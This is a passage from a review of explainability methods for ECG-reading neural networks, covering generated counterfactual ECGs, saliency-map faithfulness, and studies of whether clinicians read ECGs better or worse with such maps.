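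These rankings describe models that received measurements, and a network that reads the raw trace may work differently. Mehari and colleagues make this point and consider concept tests the closer comparison. Both approaches showed that QRS duration matters in left bundle branch block.

A fixed list of measurements also limits what a model can use. The 117 measurements include the slope of the ST segment but not its height at the J point, so a model trained on them couldn't apply the standard threshold for ST elevation. The measurement software also introduces errors. It measured a PR interval of 200 ms or less in 236 of the 796 recordings that cardiologists had labelled as AV block, and the cutoff that best separated the two groups was 184 ms.

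### Generating a counterfactual ECG

Editing a wave, choosing a concept and listing measurements all require someone to guess in advance what might matter. A *counterfactual* ECG does not require that guess. It is a version of a patient's ECG that has been altered, ideally as little as possible, so that the classifier gives a different answer. The reader compares it with the original to see what changed.

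Most small changes that flip a network's output look like noise, so researchers make the changes with a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic ECGs. Jang and colleagues used a generator called StyleGAN2. For each original ECG, they generated one version that raised the classifier's output and one that lowered it. They tested eight networks, six of which measured a known property of lead II: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the time between beats or its variability. For all six, the property changed in the same direction as the output. For example, the PR interval was longer in ECGs that raised the PR network's output.

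The results for the seventh network, which estimated the level of potassium in the blood, show which property of the T wave it used. The plain gradient map highlighted the T wave and little else. In the counterfactuals for high potassium, the T wave grew taller, the PR interval lengthened and the QRS complex widened. In those for low potassium, the T wave shrank, the P wave grew and the ST segment sagged. These are textbook effects of high and low potassium. For the eighth network, which detects atrial fibrillation, the P waves faded and the beats became irregular as the output rose from 0.01 to 0.92, but the importance map did not show the change in rhythm.

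*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same eight experiments and reports that every measured difference between original and generated ECGs was statistically significant. This shows that the generated ECGs differ from the originals, but not that the classifier's prediction depended on each difference.

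The generator could be responsible for some of the changes in a counterfactual ECG, because it has learned which features occur together in real patients. If a potassium network responds only to the height of the T wave, the generator has to make the T wave taller to raise the network's output. But tall, peaked T waves often come with a long PR interval in the generator's training data, so it may lengthen that too. The counterfactual would then show two changes even though the network uses only one. Agreement with the textbook does little to rule out this error, because a generator trained on real patients will tend to produce textbook combinations. *CoFE* (2025), another counterfactual tool for ECGs, also presents agreement with clinical knowledge as a strength.

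*ExECG* includes a likely example. Its counterfactual, which had a smaller P wave and irregular beats, raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The height of the trace also varied more from peak to peak, which the paper describes as not directly attributable to the disease. The classifier may have learned to respond to that variation, or the generator may have added it, but the picture doesn't show which.

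Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can produce unrealistic ECGs. They also list as a limitation that counterfactuals may contradict medical knowledge if the classifier relies on artefacts, although exposing such a classifier would be one of the best uses of the method. Other researchers can't fully reproduce the measurements because the measurement software is proprietary. All of the study's researchers work for Medical AI, a company one of them founded.

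Penalising unnecessary changes can limit them. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes a system that retrieves prototype ECGs, aligns them with the patient's at the R peaks and keeps the altered part of the trace small. But the most convincing check would be to make each change separately. If making only the T wave taller raises the potassium estimate as much as the full counterfactual does, and lengthening only the PR interval does not change the estimate, then the network uses the T wave and the other changes came from the generator.

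## Do the maps help clinicians?

An importance map helps clinicians if it improves their decisions about whether to act on an ECG network's predictions. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness guarantees this. A faithful map may be too hard to read in an emergency, and a plausible one may lead a clinician to accept a wrong prediction. Most researchers have asked clinicians what they think of the maps, but very few have measured how well clinicians read ECGs with them.

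### Ratings from three clinicians

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, used 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, of the kind ambulance crews record on the way to hospital. Their network detects infarctions caused by an acutely blocked coronary artery, with or without ST elevation. Three clinicians first judged from the standard ECG how likely such a blockage was. They then looked at the map and gave three ratings, each from −3 to +3:

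| What they rated | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the map | 0.96 | ± 0.92 |
| Helpfulness in identifying or ruling out a blockage | 0.66 | ± 0.98 |
| Confidence in the network's prediction | 1.71 | ± 0.56 |

Riek and colleagues call the maps slightly relevant and slightly helpful. If the spread they report for the helpfulness ratings is a standard deviation and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of those ratings were below zero.

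The clinicians were more confident in the predictions than they were impressed by the maps, so the maps were probably not the source of much of their confidence. They had formed their own opinions before they saw a map, and the network was about as accurate as their combined judgement (AUROC 0.872 against 0.855). Seeing that the network agreed with them may have been enough to reassure them.

The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues attribute this to the network's filters, which combine signals from several leads, so the map can highlight a different lead from the one with the visible change. This is plausible, since Ragonesi and colleagues got a different lead ranking when they changed the order of the leads. But the network may have used leads I and aVL themselves, because in an inferior infarction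 they often show the opposite ST change to the inferior leads. The limb leads also carry overlapping information, which makes the division of importance among them partly arbitrary. Neither of these would explain the emphasis if the obvious changes were in V1 to V4. Altering leads I and aVL and running the network again would show whether it relied on them.

The clinicians diagnosed each ECG only once, before they saw the map, so the study can't show whether seeing a map would have corrected wrong diagnoses or led clinicians to change correct ones. A low helpfulness rating could mean that the map was poor, or that the ECG was so clear that the clinician needed no help.

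### Maps for predicting sex

Doctors were more critical of maps when they had no criteria of their own for the task. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network on 5,000 PTB-XL recordings to tell men's ECGs from women's. It classified 74% of the test recordings correctly. Two physicians with experience in general and internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology then examined its Grad-CAM maps, including 15 for normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty.

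Neither physician could find a feature of the waveform that the maps consistently highlighted. They expected to see colour on the same part of every QRS complex, but the colour usually moved from beat to beat. Their confidence in the network fell after they saw the maps, and the researchers concluded that maps of this kind aren't useful in the clinic.

Hicks and colleagues had used the same explanation method for the same task, and their maps highlighted one feature, the downward slope of the R wave. But they gave their network a single median beat, while this network received ten seconds of signal. Its last convolutional layer had only five positions, one for every two seconds. The researchers took their maps from the layer before it, which had finer resolution but may still have been too coarse to mark one part of a QRS complex.

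About 93% of the women's maps were dark blue, meaning low importance, compared with 60% of the men's. The physicians suggested that the network had learned the signs of a male ECG and classified everything else as female. But Grad-CAM could produce this pattern by itself, because it sets negative totals to zero. If the network had a single output that rose for men, and the researchers mapped that output for everyone, the women's maps would be mostly dark whatever features the network used.

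Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method, not the network, for the physicians' poor impression. But other networks trained on the same data have exceeded 84% accuracy, so the physicians may have been right to trust this one less. The researchers expect their findings to apply to diagnostic networks as well, but this is uncertain because the study had only two physicians, one network and one explanation method. Diagnostic maps also differ in that a cardiologist looking at an infarction map knows where the ST segment should be abnormal.

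### What clinicians say they want

Not all clinicians want an explanation. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain, from junior doctors and general practitioners to consultants in anaesthesia and emergency medicine. Most distrusted the automated readings that ECG machines already print, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore them. They were much more hopeful about future AI, and most didn't particularly want to understand how it reached its answer as long as it was accurate. One emergency doctor said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to take in.

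The interviewees still liked seeing a result on the trace. The example they saw used a written rule to colour the trace by QT interval, with cool colours for a normal interval and warm colours for a long one. Those colours showed a measurement. An importance map shows an estimate of what a network used, so the interviewees' approval doesn't necessarily extend to it.

*Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports similarly mixed views among 12 physicians in Stockholm, none of whom had used such a system at work. One wanted to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had used. The paper also attributes to this physician the view that full transparency may be unnecessary, since doctors already rely on laboratory tests such as troponin. Another wanted firmer evidence than an AI's answer for atrial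 fibrillation, but thought the answer alone might be enough for other things.

In both studies, the clinicians were mostly discussing systems they hadn't used. The condition "provided that it is accurate" is also hard to apply to a single patient, because a network that is right for 95% of patients is still wrong for the rest, and those are the patients an explanation could help.

Some clinicians already have access to importance maps. According to Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025), the company's product PMcardio shades the more important parts of each lead in darker blue and scores each lead by removing it and measuring the effect on the prediction.

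### Could a convincing map mislead?

*Signal or noise?* found that most explanation methods gave only moderately similar maps when networks were retrained, and advised caution. In *From signal to bedside*, a published comment on that study, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) argue that the larger question is how such maps affect the reader. A cardiologist can't tell by looking whether a plausible map is faithful, so an unfaithful one may cause anchoring, which is relying too heavily on an early piece of information. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite the helpfulness rating of 0.66 and argue that a tool with so little benefit isn't harmless if it can also mislead.

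Two remarks from the British interviews suggest how this anchoring could happen. A trainee anaesthetist said that seeing part of the trace highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". A consultant worried that drawing attention to one area would mean neglecting another. But these are opinions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not measure anchoring by ECG maps; they present it as a possibility that researchers should test.

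They also criticise the Utrecht study. Its data came from one centre, all its networks had one type of architecture, the researchers tuned the settings by rule of thumb, and they didn't repeat the analysis on outside data. The maps might therefore be unstable partly because of that dataset or architecture. This is a fair objection to the results for retrained networks, especially since Wagner and colleagues' group maps of infarction agreed closely between two network designs. It is a weaker objection to the finding that different methods produce different maps, because studies on PTB-XL and on emergency patients in Boston found the same.

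Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised reader studies that compare clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who also see an explanation. They want these studies to measure diagnostic accuracy, whether readers' confidence matches how often they are right, and how often readers override the network's errors. Overrides need a separate count, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network that sorts ECGs into "infarction" and "no infarction" is right for 80 of 100 patients:

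| | Prediction alone | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses in total | 82 | 84 |

Total accuracy rises slightly with the map, but the reader accepts 14 wrong predictions instead of 8. If most of those are missed infarctions, the map has probably done harm.

### Can clinicians recognise a bad explanation?

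A map would be less dangerous if clinicians could tell when it was wrong. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) tested something similar with written explanations. They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to read 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI whose diagnoses were right in 70% of cases. A cardiologist had secretly written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

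The readers rated the correct explanations only slightly higher than the faulty ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers who gave higher ratings also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output (a correlation of 0.57). Many of these changes were for the better, and the correlation between ratings and changes from right to wrong was weaker and not significant. The 0.57 correlation doesn't show that appealing explanations caused the changes, since some readers may be more willing to accept advice. But the study gives good reason not to treat a favourable rating as evidence that an explanation is correct.

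Trust in AI rose significantly among the less experienced readers but not among the experts. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a study of 159,630 ordinary computer readings, hints at a similar pattern. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of the readings, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. However, the rate was only 28.4% for those with more than 36 years, and accepting a correct reading isn't a mistake.

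Clinicians can also give an explanation a low rating because it exposes a fault in the classifier. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) made counterfactual ECGs by replacing a few parts of a patient's trace with parts of other people's recordings until the classifier changed its answer. Medical experts saw the original and altered traces together and rated the pairs 3.69 out of 5 on average for making the diagnostic criteria more apparent. They rated two examples as misleading because the heart rate was about 50 beats per minute both before and after the change, although the altered ECG was no longer supposed to show a slow heart rate. If the altered trace was in fact classified as normal, the example revealed something useful about the classifier or its training labels.

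### Do highlighted segments improve readings?

No published study seems to have compared doctors' accuracy with and without importance maps from an ECG network. The closest is a small experiment in which a person had marked the segments. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, gave 23 physicians in Würzburg nine ECGs each. Three came without help, three had the relevant segments marked in colour and three came with a written diagnosis. The researchers told the physicians that the help came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, although all of it was correct.

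| | No help | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time spent on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between no help and the written diagnosis. The marks drew the physicians' eyes and significantly increased viewing time, but those who looked longer at the relevant segments weren't more accurate. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments or had trouble following their usual routine. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis.

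These marks were probably better than an importance map would be, because they always covered the right segments. It isn't encouraging that they helped so little, though a study this small could easily miss a real gain of ten percentage points. The experiment can't measure overreliance because the marks were never wrong. In practice, a map usually accompanies a prediction, and the researchers suggest combining the two but didn't test it.

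A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared AI predictions with and without explanations for photographs of skin lesions. The participants were primary care physicians and people without medical training (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Participants also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. Some of the explanations were text from a language model, which was especially persuasive, so the results may not apply to coloured ECGs. But they do suggest that the timing of the explanation matters. The clinicians in the chest-pain study judged each ECG before they saw its map, which may protect against anchoring better than showing the ECG and map together.

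*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) registered a randomised experiment to test this directly on ECGs, with about 130 physicians and medical students. Participants first diagnose ECGs without help. In a second round, one group sees the network's estimated probability of infarction, and the other sees the same probability with Grad-CAM highlights. The experiment was due to finish in December 2025, but no results seem to have been published.

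The study's main outcomes are diagnostic accuracy and how close the participants' estimates come to the network's. Closer agreement could mean that the highlights helped people recognise good advice or that they made bad advice more persuasive. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to separately analyse the ECGs that the network got wrong.
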